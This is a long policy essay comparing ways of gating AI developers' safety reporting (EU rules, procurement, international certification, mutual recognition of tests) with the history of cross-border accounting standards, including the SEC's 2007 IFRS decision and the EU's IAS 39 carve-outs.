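Checking the reports is harder for the EU than it was for the SEC, because AI developers choose most of their own tests. An SEC accountant could compare a company's figures with a detailed rulebook and ask for a correction, but an AI Office official who doubts a low score for dangerous capabilities may have to rerun the test.

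A government can refuse to buy from a developer that doesn't report in a set format. American agencies already have a similar rule for cloud software, which generally needs a security authorization before they can use it. Developers want government customers for more than the immediate revenue. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1.

Public procurement has two weaknesses that the SEC's control over listing did not have. First, a developer that one ministry turns away can sell to another. Second, an army or intelligence agency that wants the best available model has a reason to overlook a missing safety report, whereas the SEC gained nothing by letting a company with poor financial reports into the market.

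Trager and colleagues propose jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforce them. It would not certify individual companies. Participating countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export inputs such as advanced chips to those countries.

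Civil aviation is the model for tying market access to safety standards. The UN's aviation agency writes the standards, and the American aviation regulator checks whether other countries enforce them. If a country falls short, the United States can bar its airlines. Trager and colleagues suggest that each certified country should also have to put the trade restrictions into its own law. Governments would then need political will to avoid punishing a country that broke the agreement, whereas they usually need it to impose a punishment. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if an important country left, others might follow and the system could fall apart.

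The proposal also lets each country inspect its own developers, because international inspectors could learn secrets that help others build dangerous models. Smaller countries could ask the organization to inspect for them. But under this arrangement, everyone else must trust the American and Chinese regulators to report honestly on their own companies.

### Four hard cases

The three gates cover different developers and different stages of a model's life.

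| Case | EU market rule | Government procurement | Jurisdictional certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used only inside the company that built it | Mostly outside the rules | Only if a contract asks about it | Covered if the country licenses training |
| Open-weight model | Developer has duties, but nobody can recall the copies | Stops official use only | Could act before training, with little effect after release |
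| Privately held developer | Covered | Covered if it sells to the government | Covered |
| Developer that stays out of the market | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if its home country takes part |

The EU rules have a clear advantage over stock exchange rules because they apply regardless of who owns the developer. OpenAI must meet them even if it never sells shares to the public. The other cases are more difficult because shares and AI models differ in ways that matter for controlling access to a market.

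If a developer trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research, there is no sale for the EU to regulate. The Act's introductory text excludes models used purely for internal processes if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps write the code for the developer's next commercial product might or might not be excluded. Models can be dangerous before they are sold. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed to investors happened during its own tests.

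Certification could cover this model if countries adopted the licences that Trager and colleagues describe. A company would need a licence to develop a model using more than about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and would have to give regulators information before training began. Large data centres would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed developers, who need it even if they have no customers. California's SB 53 also covers internal use, but it requires confidential summaries from developers rather than controlling access.

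Open-weight models cause problems after release. The Chinese developer Moonshot, for example, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone with suitable computers can copy and run them.

When an exchange suspends a company's shares, trading there stops. If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi from the EU, Moonshot and the websites that host the weights could take the weights down, but people who had already downloaded them would keep their copies. The Commission could fine Moonshot, but it might have difficulty collecting the money if the company had little business in Europe. A procurement rule could prevent government offices from using the model, but it would not prevent criminals from running it.

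An import ban on products made with Kimi would also be hard to enforce. If a firm in Brazil adapted Kimi to design furniture and shipped the chairs to Europe, a customs officer couldn't tell from a chair which model designed it, and the firm might not say. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export controls would have to change. Limits on chips would work better because they apply before the model exists, but only if the developer couldn't get enough chips elsewhere.

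A developer can also respond to a market's entry requirements by staying out, as some foreign companies did with New York. In 2024 Meta cited unpredictable regulation when it withheld from the EU versions of its Llama models that could interpret images. An American who could not buy a German company's shares in New York lost an investment opportunity, but the company's accounts did that person no harm. A European gains less protection when a developer stays away, because a model sold only in the United States could still help someone attack a hospital's computers in Lyon.

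Certification is better at covering developers that sell nothing in Europe, because every developer in a certified country would have to meet the minimum standard. But most frontier developers are in the United States and China. The United States can bar the airlines of a small country at little cost to itself, but a ban on goods made with Chinese AI could cover much of what China exports, and China could respond with a ban of its own. The threat of a ban would probably work on countries with little frontier AI. For the United States and China, certification would depend on both governments wanting the standards.

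## Accepting another country's standards: the United States case

A government can reduce the reporting burden on foreign companies without changing its own accounting standards by accepting reports prepared under other standards. The SEC did this in 2007, when it stopped requiring foreign companies that used IFRS and sought American investors to reconcile their accounts to U.S. standards. It kept considering IFRS for American companies for several more years but never adopted it. In 2025 the SEC's chairman warned that the reconciliation requirement might return.

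### The Norwalk Agreement

For years the SEC had hoped that the two rulebooks would become similar enough to make the reconciliation unnecessary. In September 2002 the IASB met the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US GAAP, in Norwalk, Connecticut. The two boards promised to do their best to make their existing standards compatible and to coordinate later projects to keep them compatible. The energy company Enron had collapsed less than a year before, after using detailed American rules to keep debts off its balance sheet, and American standard-setters were unusually willing to look abroad.

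The boards faced no penalty for breaking the promise, and each still voted on its own text. The outside pressure came from the SEC, whose chief accountant suggested in 2005 that the reconciliation requirement could end by 2009 if the boards kept making progress.

Their main success was the standard on revenue. American companies had separate rules for software, property, films and other industries, so they could report similar sales differently. IFRS had two short standards with little guidance on sales that bundle several things together. Suppose a phone company charges a total of 1,200 for a two-year contract that includes a "free" phone. Sold separately, the phone would cost 300 and the service 1,200. Under the new standard, the company identifies the contract, lists what it has promised, works out the total price, divides that price among the promises, and records revenue as it delivers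 each one. The phone makes up a fifth of the combined separate prices, so the company records 240 when it hands over the phone and 40 a month after that.

The American and international accounting boards issued almost identical revenue standards in May 2014, twelve years after they started, but the two versions still differ in places. For example, a company may apply the standard to a contract only if it is "probable" that the customer will pay. Under IFRS, "probable" means more likely than not, while in American practice it means a likelihood of about 75% or 80%. The boards knew about this difference and kept it because each already used the word in its own way in its other standards.

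The boards' work on loan losses went worse, although both agreed that the old rule was bad. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank generally recorded a loss on a loan only when it had evidence that the loss had already happened. Critics said this led banks to record losses that were too small and too late, and the G20 governments asked for a common replacement. The boards worked on one together until 2012, when the FASB dropped the joint model after Americans complained that it was hard to understand, apply and audit.

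Suppose a bank makes five-year loans totaling 1,000,000 and expects to lose 10,000 a year on them. Under IFRS 9, which the IASB finished in 2014, the bank sets aside 10,000 at the start to cover losses from defaults expected within twelve months. It sets aside expected losses over a loan's remaining life only after the loan has become significantly riskier. Under the American rule, issued in 2016, the bank sets aside about 50,000 at the start to cover all five years.

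The IASB objected to the American method because banks already charge interest to cover the losses they expect, so a fairly priced loan would show a loss on the day the bank made it. The FASB thought one measure for all loans was simpler and gave a fuller picture of what a bank might lose. American bank supervisors, who also use these figures, had long wanted large reserves.

The two projects suggest that agreeing to replace a rule is not enough for convergence. On revenue, neither board wanted to protect an old method, and companies on both sides of the Atlantic had similar complaints. On loans, each board had influential users at home, and the two groups wanted different things from the same number. Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards* lists leases, hedging and insurance as other topics on which the boards diverged.

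### The 2007 rule

Before convergence was finished, the SEC voted to accept foreign companies' IFRS accounts without a reconciliation, starting with financial years that ended after 15 November 2007. About a week before the vote, its chairman, Christopher Cox, argued that a common language is often worth more than several competing ones, even if each has some claim to be better, according to IAS Plus' *SEC Chairman comments on dropping IFRS reconciliation* (2007).

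To avoid reconciling its accounts to US GAAP, a company had to state "explicitly and unreservedly" that they complied with IFRS as the IASB issued it, and its auditor had to agree without qualification. A company that departed from the IASB's text, or used a national version that conflicted with it, still had to reconcile.

Many of those who supported the change wanted the SEC to also accept the EU's version of IFRS, which left out part of a standard on hedging. Others suggested letting companies reconcile their home accounts to IFRS instead of US GAAP. The SEC refused both, because either would do less to encourage a single set of standards. It made only a two-year exception for European companies that had already used the EU's looser hedging rule, and these had to reconcile their accounts to the IASB's text. Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Lloyds had told the SEC that they did not use the looser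 rule. The SEC therefore rewarded companies for following the international text exactly, which the IASB had no power to make them do.

### The investors who objected

The SEC received about 125 letters on the proposal. Most respondents supported a single set of global standards, but some investor representatives thought it was too early to drop the reconciliation. These included the CFA Institute (a professional body for investment analysts), the Investors Technical Advisory Committee (which advised the FASB), the hedge fund Maverick Capital and the accounting research firm R.G. Associates.

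Critics argued that the remaining differences were still large and that investors would no longer see them. Suppose a carmaker earns 300 before development costs and spends 100 developing a new model. Under US GAAP, it normally charges the whole 100 at once and reports a profit of 200. Under IFRS, development spending becomes an asset once the project is far enough along. If all 100 qualifies and the company spreads the cost over five years, starting this year, it charges 20 and reports a profit of 280. A reconciliation to US GAAP would have shown the difference of 80.

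The objectors also saw the reconciliation as a check on quality, and no global enforcer existed to replace it. SEC staff had reviewed IFRS accounts from more than 100 foreign companies and published a list of problems. Some letters cited the list as evidence that companies were not yet applying the standards consistently, and described the reconciliation as a way for auditors to catch mistakes.

Their third argument was that if the SEC ended the reconciliation first, foreign companies and governments would have less reason to keep supporting convergence. They had supported it partly because it would end the reconciliation.

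Supporters replied that few investors used the tables. Novartis and Nokia said analysts rarely asked about theirs, and Goldman Sachs was among the users who found them of little help. The SEC's staff said the problems they found in IFRS accounts were no more widespread or serious than those in US GAAP accounts. The SEC asked whether IFRS were good standards, whether the IASB wrote them by a sound process, and whether investors could work with the results. It concluded that it did not need any particular degree of convergence.

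The objectors' prediction about convergence is hard to judge. The boards kept working together for years after the reconciliation ended and finished the revenue standard, but the programme eventually stopped with many differences remaining. The quarrel over loan losses would probably have happened anyway, since it came from disagreements between users on each side and not from a lack of interest among foreign companies.

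Several investors also worried about the IASB's dependence on voluntary donations. The SEC considered the board's funding, governance and independence significant, but said that supporting reforms already under way would do more good than keeping the reconciliation. This reasoning became important again eighteen years later.

### Why American companies kept US GAAP

Allowing foreign companies that sold shares in New York to use IFRS raised the question of whether American companies could use it too. In August 2007 the SEC asked for comments on giving them the choice. In November 2008 it proposed a timetable under which it might require them to use IFRS from 2014.

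In July 2012, the SEC's staff published their final report on using IFRS in the United States. They made no recommendation for or against it, but they reported that the vast majority of participants in the American markets did not support making the IASB's standards binding there. The participants' objections were mostly practical. American laws, regulations and loan contracts referred to US GAAP, and thousands of companies, including small ones with no foreign investors, would have to change their systems. The staff also found gaps in the international standards, uneven application from one country to another, and a weak funding base. The SEC never voted to adopt the standards.

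Adoption would have cost far more than recognition, partly because American companies that use LIFO would have paid more tax. Recognition raised nobody's taxes and saved foreign companies the cost of preparing a second set of figures. It shifted part of that cost to American investors who wanted comparable figures, because they had to estimate the differences themselves.

Recognition also left the SEC's other powers in place. Its staff still review foreign companies' accounts and send back questions, but they now check the accounts against the IASB's text.

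### Europe's test of equivalence

The EU had the same problem with American, Japanese and other companies whose securities traded in Europe. In April 2007 American and European leaders agreed to work towards accepting each other's standards by 2009. Their agreement was a political statement, not a treaty, and each side acted under its own law.

In December 2007 the European Commission adopted a regulation with a useful test of whether another country's standards were equivalent to IFRS. They were equivalent if investors could use them to assess a company much as they would with IFRS accounts, and would probably make the same decisions about buying, keeping or selling its securities. Neither the rules nor the profits had to match. A carmaker's accounts could be equivalent even if its profit was 200 under one set of standards and 280 under the other, provided that the notes gave readers enough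 information to understand the difference.

In December 2008 the European Commission accepted US and Japanese GAAP. It accepted the Chinese, Canadian, South Korean and Indian standards only until the end of 2011, because those countries had promised to move towards IFRS but had not finished. In 2012 it accepted the Chinese, Canadian and South Korean standards without a time limit and gave India more time. India's extension covered financial years starting before April 2016, by which point India was bringing in new standards based on IFRS.

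Time limits let the EU accept foreign accounts before it was sure of them and gave the other government a date to work towards. The SEC set no deadline for improvements to the IASB's funding, although it had counted on them.

### The threat to withdraw recognition

Paul Atkins voted to end the reconciliation requirement as an SEC commissioner in 2007. On 10 September 2025, after returning as chairman, he told an OECD meeting in Paris that the SEC might have to reconsider that decision. *Chairman Atkins on FPIs, IFRS, CSRD & AI* (Ervine, 2025) reports that he said one of the original reasons for the decision might no longer hold without "full, stable funding" for the IASB.

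Atkins complained about the IFRS Foundation's second board, which since 2021 has written standards on how companies report climate and other sustainability risks. He feared that the Foundation would neglect accounting, and that accounting standards might become a "backdoor" for political or social aims. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility* (2025) pointed out that a change would affect companies such as Shell and Rio Tinto, which file IFRS accounts with the SEC.

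The Foundation replied that investors had asked for the second board, that the two boards "operate and are funded independently", and that neither board's standards impose requirements on the other's. Ho reports in *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies’ Use of Global Accounting Standards in US* that the Foundation also said it was halfway through a two-year programme that included a long-term funding strategy.

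In December 2025 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, repeated the concern and said that most of the money given to the Foundation went to sustainability. Both sides could be right. If donors who pay for climate standards would not have paid for accounting, the sustainability board takes no money from the accounting board, but it may still distract the people who run the Foundation. At the same conference, Hohl also called for the FASB and the IASB to work together more closely.

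Some Americans want the reconciliation back for reasons unrelated to funding. Dennis Beresford, a former FASB chairman, told Ho that convergence no longer seemed to be a priority and that the SEC should seriously consider restoring the reconciliation. Jack Ciesielski, the founder of R.G. Associates, which was one of the objectors in 2007, said that the reconciliation tables had shown how close the two sets of standards were in practice. Since 2007 the boards have had no such evidence from companies' own figures.

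After the speech, the Foundation's Trustees discussed the SEC's feedback at their October 2025 meeting, and the IFRS Foundation (2025) acknowledged that just over a quarter of the jurisdictions requiring its accounting standards helped to pay for them. In August 2026 the IFRS Foundation (2026) approved a five-year plan with separate projections for the two boards. Under the plan, the Foundation will ask more countries and market participants to contribute, earn more from licensing, cut each board to ten members by 2028, and let the IASB spend its reserves until steadier funding arrives. The separate projections address part of Atkins's complaint, but spending reserves is harder to describe as stable funding.

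The IASB and the FASB are still in talks and held a joint meeting on 5 June (IASB, 2026). The SEC's exemption for IFRS was still in force in mid-2026.

Foreign companies could also lose the exemption if the SEC changes the definition of a "foreign private issuer", the status a company needs to use it. The SEC asked whether it should do so in its *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (June 2025). Pinsent Masons' *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime* explains why. In 2003 the companies filing the usual annual report for foreign companies came most often from Canada and the United Kingdom. By 2023 they were most often incorporated in the Cayman Islands and run from mainland China, and most filers had shares that traded almost entirely in the United States. The SEC had assumed that these companies were strictly regulated at home, which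 may no longer be true for many of them.

The options include requiring a company to be listed on a major foreign exchange, or to come from a country whose oversight the SEC considers strong. A company that failed the new test would have to prepare its accounts under US GAAP, even if the SEC left its 2007 rule unchanged. The SEC is also considering mutual recognition with selected countries, similar to its existing system for Canadian companies. In May 2026 it largely left foreign companies out of a package of reforms until this review is complete, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026).

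The SEC could grant recognition without a treaty, and it can withdraw it without any other government's agreement. It would only have to propose a rule, take comments and vote. This makes recognition useful for influencing a foreign body, but risky for a company to rely on when planning ten years ahead. The influence can also extend beyond accounting. The law firm Linklaters notes that Atkins used the same speech to attack European sustainability laws.

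### California's clause on federal rules

SB 53's clause on federal incident-reporting rules is a small version of the 2007 rule. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and its purpose is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The federal text need not require any report to California. If a developer tells the office that it will follow the federal standard, California treats it as complying as long as it meets that standard. A developer that violates the standard also violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal text no longer meets the conditions.

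This clause is in some ways better drafted than the American accounting rule, because a developer can see in advance what would end the arrangement. It is also much narrower. It covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to meet California's requirements for a safety framework and a transparency report even if Congress imposed stricter ones. Congress has not passed any of the federal AI bills, so the clause has had little to apply to.

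The SEC still receives the IFRS accounts of foreign companies, but under SB 53, a developer's incident reports could go only to a federal agency. California could then punish a developer for failing to file a report that the state would not have received anyway. The state could avoid this weakness by designating only federal rules that let it see the reports.

The EU has no similar arrangement for frontier models. Under its AI Act, foreign bodies can test some high-risk products, such as certain medical devices that use AI, but only if their country has signed an agreement with the EU. A developer that has not signed the Code of Practice may try to show in other ways that it meets its duties, and could cite reports it has written elsewhere. The Commission would then have to judge these reports company by company, which its equivalence decisions in accounting were meant to avoid.

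### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The closest thing to a common international report for AI is a questionnaire based on the Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, opened the questionnaire in February 2025 and published the first 20 responses that April. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI responded, as did many Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank, but Chinese developers did not.

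The original questionnaire asks how an organization finds and tests for risks, protects its systems, informs the public, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content, and supports research and wider social aims. Much of this overlaps with what the EU requires for models with systemic risk. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them.

| Subject | What the questionnaire covers | What the EU requires in addition |
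|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How the organization tests for risks | Results for each model, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Security | General practices against theft and attack | Protection adequate for the particular model |
| Incidents | How the organization handles and shares them | A report to the authorities on each serious incident |
| Documentation | What the organization publishes about its systems | Technical documents on each model, ready for regulators |

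Under the accounting test of equivalence, the EU could not accept the questionnaire as it stands. An official who read only a company's answers would learn that it tests whether its models help with biological weapons, but not how its latest model scored. That official could not make the same decision about the model as someone who had read the full report sent to Brussels.

California's system cards come closer to the EU's model report, since they contain results. The EU might accept them for some purposes if developers added the missing parts, much as foreign companies added a table to accounts they had already prepared. The EU's report can't replace a system card in California. It would probably give California's officials more information, but it is confidential, and SB 53 exists partly so that the public can read what developers have found.

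The questionnaire is still useful, much as the international standards were before 1995, because it gets companies in many countries used to answering the same questions, at little cost, before any regulator accepts the answers. The IASC's standards gained legal force only after securities regulators told the IASC what was missing. AI regulators could likewise tell the OECD what a report would need before they would accept it.

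### Accepting another institute's tests

A government might instead recognize other governments' test results. This matters most to countries whose institutes cannot test frontier models before release. The American and British institutes have tested some models early under voluntary agreements with developers, but a country such as Kenya has little chance of getting the same access.

In the 2024 pilot, an institute that accepted Singapore's first mathematics score without checking it would have relied on a faulty result, but it could have found the fault by reading the logs. So for ordinary tests with fixed answers, accepting another institute's score seems feasible if the logs come with it.

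Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share. The questions may be secret, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon can contain information about building one. A developer may also have agreed to the test only if the institute kept the details private. The second institute then gets the conclusion without the logs, much like a reader who has an audit opinion but not the accounts.

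Chemical safety offers a working precedent. Since 1981, OECD countries have had to accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed the OECD's test methods and its rules of good laboratory practice. National inspectors check the laboratories, and the countries send teams to check each other's inspectors. A company can test a pesticide on rats once instead of once per country. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the pesticide.

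AI institutes could copy that division. Britain might accept an American test result, such as a model completing 40% of a set of hacking tasks with safeguards off and ten attempts per task, and still disagree with the Americans about whether the model is too dangerous to release. The guidance the institutes' network published in July 2026 is a start on shared methods, but nobody checks whether institutes follow it.

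### What to check before accepting

The SEC had unusually good information when it accepted IFRS. Foreign companies had filed reconciled figures in their annual reports since 1982, so SEC staff could compare a company's profit under IFRS with its profit under American rules for the same year and ask the company to explain the gap. The staff knew which accounting topics produced large differences. An AI regulator could gain similar knowledge by requiring developers to run one agreed set of tests, under fixed conditions, alongside whatever their home countries require. After several model releases, the regulator would know how the two sets of results relate and could drop the extra tests if they added little.

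A regulator deciding whether to accept foreign AI safety reports would also need to know who checks them in their home country. The SEC's 2007 rule required an auditor's opinion on compliance with the IASB's exact text, and the SEC had a work plan with European regulators for avoiding conflicting rulings on that text. No comparable profession yet gives opinions on AI safety reports under a common standard. A foreign regulator could partly make up for this if it read every report closely and were willing to share its findings, but not if it only filed the reports, even if its law looked strict.

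Conditions can change after a state has accepted another's reports. The SEC saw changes in both the IASB's finances and the home countries of the foreign companies it regulates. A rule on AI could set a date for review, as the EU did for Indian accounts, and list the changes that would end recognition sooner. These should include a developer moving its testing to a country with weaker supervision, or a foreign institute losing its access to unreleased models.

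The recognizing state also has to keep some ability to run tests itself. If it relies entirely on another country's institute, its own specialists will leave or fall behind within a few model generations, and it will not be able to tell when the other institute's work has gotten worse. Rerunning a small sample of the accepted tests each year would cost much less than repeating them all, and would keep the threat to withdraw recognition credible.

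## Adopting a standard with exceptions

When the SEC insisted on the IASB's own text in 2007, the EU's version already differed from it. A government that adopts the international standards has to write them into its own law, and in doing so can leave out a passage it dislikes. Accountants call this a carve-out. The EU made two in 2004, both from IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments. It expected them to last about a year, but one is still in force.

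### How the EU endorses a standard

The EU's 2002 regulation required listed companies to use IFRS, but it did not turn everything the IASB might write into European law. According to EY's *IFRS accounting standards adopted by the European Union* (2026), the Commission did not want to give a private organization outside its influence a permanent power to make EU rules. Each new standard or amendment therefore goes through endorsement:

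1. The IASB issues the text.
2. EFRAG, a private advisory group of accountants, analysts, academics and company representatives, advises the Commission on whether to endorse it.
3. The Commission drafts a regulation and submits it to the Accounting Regulatory Committee, where the member states vote.
4. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have three months to object.
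5. The Commission adopts the regulation and publishes it, and the standard becomes binding.

This can take well over a year. The IASB issued IFRS 18, on how companies lay out their accounts, in April 2024. EFRAG gave its advice in May 2025 and the committee voted that September, but the Commission had not adopted the standard by the end of the year.

For the EU to adopt a standard, it has to be compatible with a "true and fair view" of the company, serve the "European public good", and produce information of good enough quality. The regulation that sets these tests does not define the public good. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) N° 1606/2002 of 19 July 2002* (2015) describes three choices: adopt the standard, reject it, or adopt it without certain provisions. The regulation does not explicitly allow the Commission to add anything.

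### The banks' objection

IAS 39 covered loans, deposits, bonds and derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Companies had to report derivatives at market value and count every change in that value as profit or loss, but they kept most loans and deposits at cost. This caused trouble for banks, which use derivatives to offset risks in their loans and deposits. When interest rates moved, the accounts showed a gain or loss on the derivative but no matching change in the loan or deposit it protected.

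Hedge accounting solves this by letting a company report both sides together. IAS 39 allowed it only under strict conditions, which many European banks said they could not meet for their demand deposits, the money that customers can withdraw at any time. Most customers leave it in place, and new deposits roughly replace withdrawals, so banks treat the stable part as cheap long-term funding. The IASB based its rule on the customer's contractual right to withdraw. EFRAG's *DRM* (2021) explains that a bank could not value a demand deposit at less than the customer could ask for today, so for accounting purposes the deposit had no interest-rate risk to hedge.

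A hypothetical bank holds €100 million of demand deposits that pay no interest, and lends the money at a floating rate, now 2%. Because its income would fall if rates fell, it signs a five-year swap under which it receives a fixed 2% on €100 million and pays the floating rate. It can now expect €2 million a year whatever happens to rates.

Rates then rise to 3%. The bank collects €3 million a year on its loans and pays a net €1 million on the swap, leaving the planned €2 million. But anyone who took over the swap would owe €1 million a year for five years. At 3%, those payments are worth about €4.6 million today, so the swap has lost that much value.

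| € million | Full IAS 39 | With the carve-out |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the swap | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| Change in the deposits | 0 | +4.6 |
| Effect on profit when rates rise | −4.6 | 0 |
| Income in each of the next five years, if rates stay at 3% | about 2.9 | 2 |
| Total over the five years | about 10 | 10 |

With the carve-out, the bank may treat the deposits as five-year funding. Because this funding is free, it is worth more to the bank when rates are 3% than when they are 2%, and the increase in value cancels the loss on the swap. Under the full standard, the deposits stay at €100 million, so the bank reports the swap loss at once and recovers it later through higher income.

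Which version is more accurate depends on whether customers keep their deposits at the bank. If they do, the full standard shows a loss that the bank never suffers. If they all move their money to accounts that pay 3%, the bank has to replace it by borrowing at 3%. It then makes no profit on its loans and still pays €1 million a year on the swap, so the €4.6 million loss was real and the financial statements prepared with the carve-out omitted it.

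The banks also wanted relief on mortgages that customers can repay early. In EFRAG's example, a bank has €100 million of fixed-rate loans, expects customers to repay €35 million early, and hedges €60 million. With the carve-out, the bank can treat the last €60 million to be repaid as the hedged part, so early repayments don't affect its hedge accounting until they exceed €40 million. Under the IASB's text, it has to hedge a percentage of the whole portfolio, so part of any unexpected change in repayments affects its profit.

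### Five votes for and six against

French banks led the campaign against IAS 39. It peaked when President Jacques Chirac wrote to Romano Prodi, the president of the Commission, about the standard's shortcomings, according to GlobalCapital's *Proposed Changes To IAS 39 Lead To Regulatory Headache In Europe*. The IASB made a concession before any EU vote. Risk.net's *European Commission welcomes IASB compromise* reports that the board decided to try to allow "macro-hedging", in which a single derivative covers many positions.

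When EFRAG's experts voted on the standard, five supported endorsement and six opposed it, according to EFRAG's *IAS 39 Amendments*. The group needed a majority in favour to recommend endorsement and two thirds against to recommend rejection. With about 55% against, it could recommend neither.

The Commission was running out of time, because listed companies had to start using the standards on 1 January 2005. In July 2004 the responsible commissioner, Frits Bolkestein, proposed removing 17 paragraphs from IAS 39 (IAS Plus, *EU might delete 17 paragraphs from IAS 39 before endorsing*, 2004). The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum of the Commission Services on the Proposal for a Regulation* (2004) compared this with two alternatives. One was to exempt banks from the whole standard, which only a few member states supported. The other was to delay the standard for everyone, which would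 have rewarded companies that had prepared late and removed the pressure on the IASB to fix the problems.

The Commission also had to show that it could legally endorse part of a standard, since the regulation seemed to treat each standard as a whole. It argued that a single standard can cover separate subjects, and that it could leave out one subject if the rest of the standard still worked.

The member states' committee approved the plan on 1 October, and the Commission adopted it on 19 November. The EU had endorsed about 95% of the text, according to the announcement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *European Commission Endorses IAS 39* (2004). Bolkestein called the two carve-outs "purely temporary".

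IAS 39 let companies value any financial asset or liability at market prices, and one of the EU's carve-outs removed this option for liabilities. The European Central Bank and bank supervisors had raised concerns about the option, and EU company law did not let companies value their own debt this way. With the option, a company close to failure that owed 100 on its bonds could report a gain of 40 if investors doubted it would repay and the bonds' price fell to 60.

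The second carve-out, which was optional, relaxed the hedging rules. According to IAS Plus' *ARC endorses IAS 39 with two parts modified* (2004), a member state could require the unmodified rules, and a company could choose them even where its government allowed the looser version.

### One carve-out ended and the other stayed

The IASB narrowed the market-value option in 2005, and the Commission endorsed the new text that November. Agence Europe's *Commission endorses IAS 39 Fair Value Option* (2005) reported unanimous support from the member states. The change applied from 1 January 2005, so companies could prepare that year's accounts without the carve-out.

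The Commission had hoped for a solution on hedging by September 2005, but the banks and the IASB never agreed on one. When IFRS 9 replaced most of IAS 39 in 2018, companies could keep the old hedging rules until the IASB finished a new model for this kind of risk, so the carve-out stayed in place too.

In December 2025 the IASB finally proposed that model in its *Exposure Draft Risk Mitigating Accounting* (2025), where it also asked whether to withdraw what is left of IAS 39. EFRAG's *Draft Comment Letter* (2026) suggests a rather long transition and takes no position yet on much of the proposal. The IASB had tentatively decided in 2018 that its new model should cover stable demand deposits, which was the main thing banks had asked for in 2004. The exception therefore seems likely to end through a move in the international rule towards the European one, more than two decades after the EU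 called it temporary.

### How many banks used it

*The global financial reporting language* (IFRS Foundation, 2016) reported that the carve-out affected fewer than two dozen banks, out of about 8,000 listed companies in Europe. That figure looks too low today. For EFRAG's *Summary of survey results on current practices in dynamic interest rate risk* (2025), 26 banks and financial groups answered questions about banking, and 19 of the 21 that commented on the carve-out used it. This one survey therefore found almost as many users as the Foundation had counted in all of Europe. More than half of the 26 had assets above €500 billion.

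Use of the carve-out varies with the kind of mortgage people take out. EFRAG's *Dynamic risk management* (2022) reports that large and small Italian banks have used it widely since 2005, because most of their lending is at fixed rates. Portuguese banks don't use it, because their mortgages have variable rates. German banks showed little interest at first, but began to use it more when interest rates fell and more borrowers repaid early.

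The effect on a single year's profit can be large. One bank gave EFRAG its results under both versions:

| Net result, € million | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU version | 4,010 | 4,651 | 4,905 | 4,703 | 4,781 | 2,485 |
| IASB version | 4,926 | 4,975 | 5,464 | 4,761 | 3,903 | 2,251 |

In 2015 the EU version showed 916 less profit, and in 2019 it showed 878 more. The six-year totals differed by only about 3%. As in the invented example, the carve-out mostly shifted the bank's reported profit between years. An investor who looked only at 2018 and 2019 would have seen a small improvement under one version and an 18% fall under the other.

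Deutsche Bank told the SEC in 2007 that it did not use the looser rule allowed by the European carve-out, but it now does. It published two versions of its annual results for 2025, one with the carve-out and one without it for US reporting purposes (Deutsche Bank, 2026). Banks that don't file in the United States have no such reason to publish the second version.

### October 2008

The EU's next intervention in IAS 39 changed the standard worldwide, and the EU did not have to remove a word.

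IAS 39 required banks to value securities held for trading at market prices and did not let them reclassify those securities later into a category valued at cost. When the prices of mortgage securities collapsed in 2008, the losses directly reduced banks' reported profits. American rules allowed reclassification in rare circumstances, and European ministers argued that this put their banks at a disadvantage. On 7 October, the EU's finance ministers asked for a quick change. The Commission was ready to remove the restriction from the EU's version of the standard if the IASB did not act.

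The IASB normally publishes a proposal and takes comments for several months. On 13 October, with its trustees' consent, it issued an amendment without consultation. The amendment let banks move some assets out of the trading category and backdate the move to 1 July. The EU endorsed it two days later.

The backdating mattered most. Suppose a bank held securities worth 90 on 1 July and 70 on 30 September. Under the old rule it reported a loss of 20 for the quarter. Under the new one it could reclassify the securities at their July value and report no loss, unless it now expected the borrowers to default. Deutsche Bank used the amendment and reported a small profit before tax for that quarter. Without it, the bank would have reported more than €800 million of further write-downs and a loss.

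The IASB's chairman, David Tweedie, later defended the decision, saying the EU's alternative of deleting the restriction would have been worse because banks could have moved assets with fewer limits. The amendment required banks to disclose what they had moved and how using market values would have changed their results, so a careful reader could undo the effect. But it also gave the same option to Australian and South African banks, whose governments had not asked for it.

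### China, India and Japan

Other large Asian economies wrote their exceptions into national standards with names of their own.

China's standards follow IFRS closely but differ on some points that matter to its regulators. Suppose a company reduces the recorded value of a factory from 100 to 60, and the factory's value later recovers. IFRS requires the company to add back some or all of the reduction, which increases its profit. Chinese rules prohibit this for factories and similar assets, because companies had used such reversals to report profits instead of losses.

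Another Chinese difference led the IASB to change the international standard. IFRS required a company to disclose its dealings with other companies under the same owner. The Chinese state owns so many companies that a state-owned steelmaker would have had to list its dealings with its bank, railway and electricity supplier. Chinese rules did not treat companies as related merely because the state controlled them both. In 2009 the IASB relaxed the requirement for state-controlled companies everywhere, while still asking them to report significant transactions.

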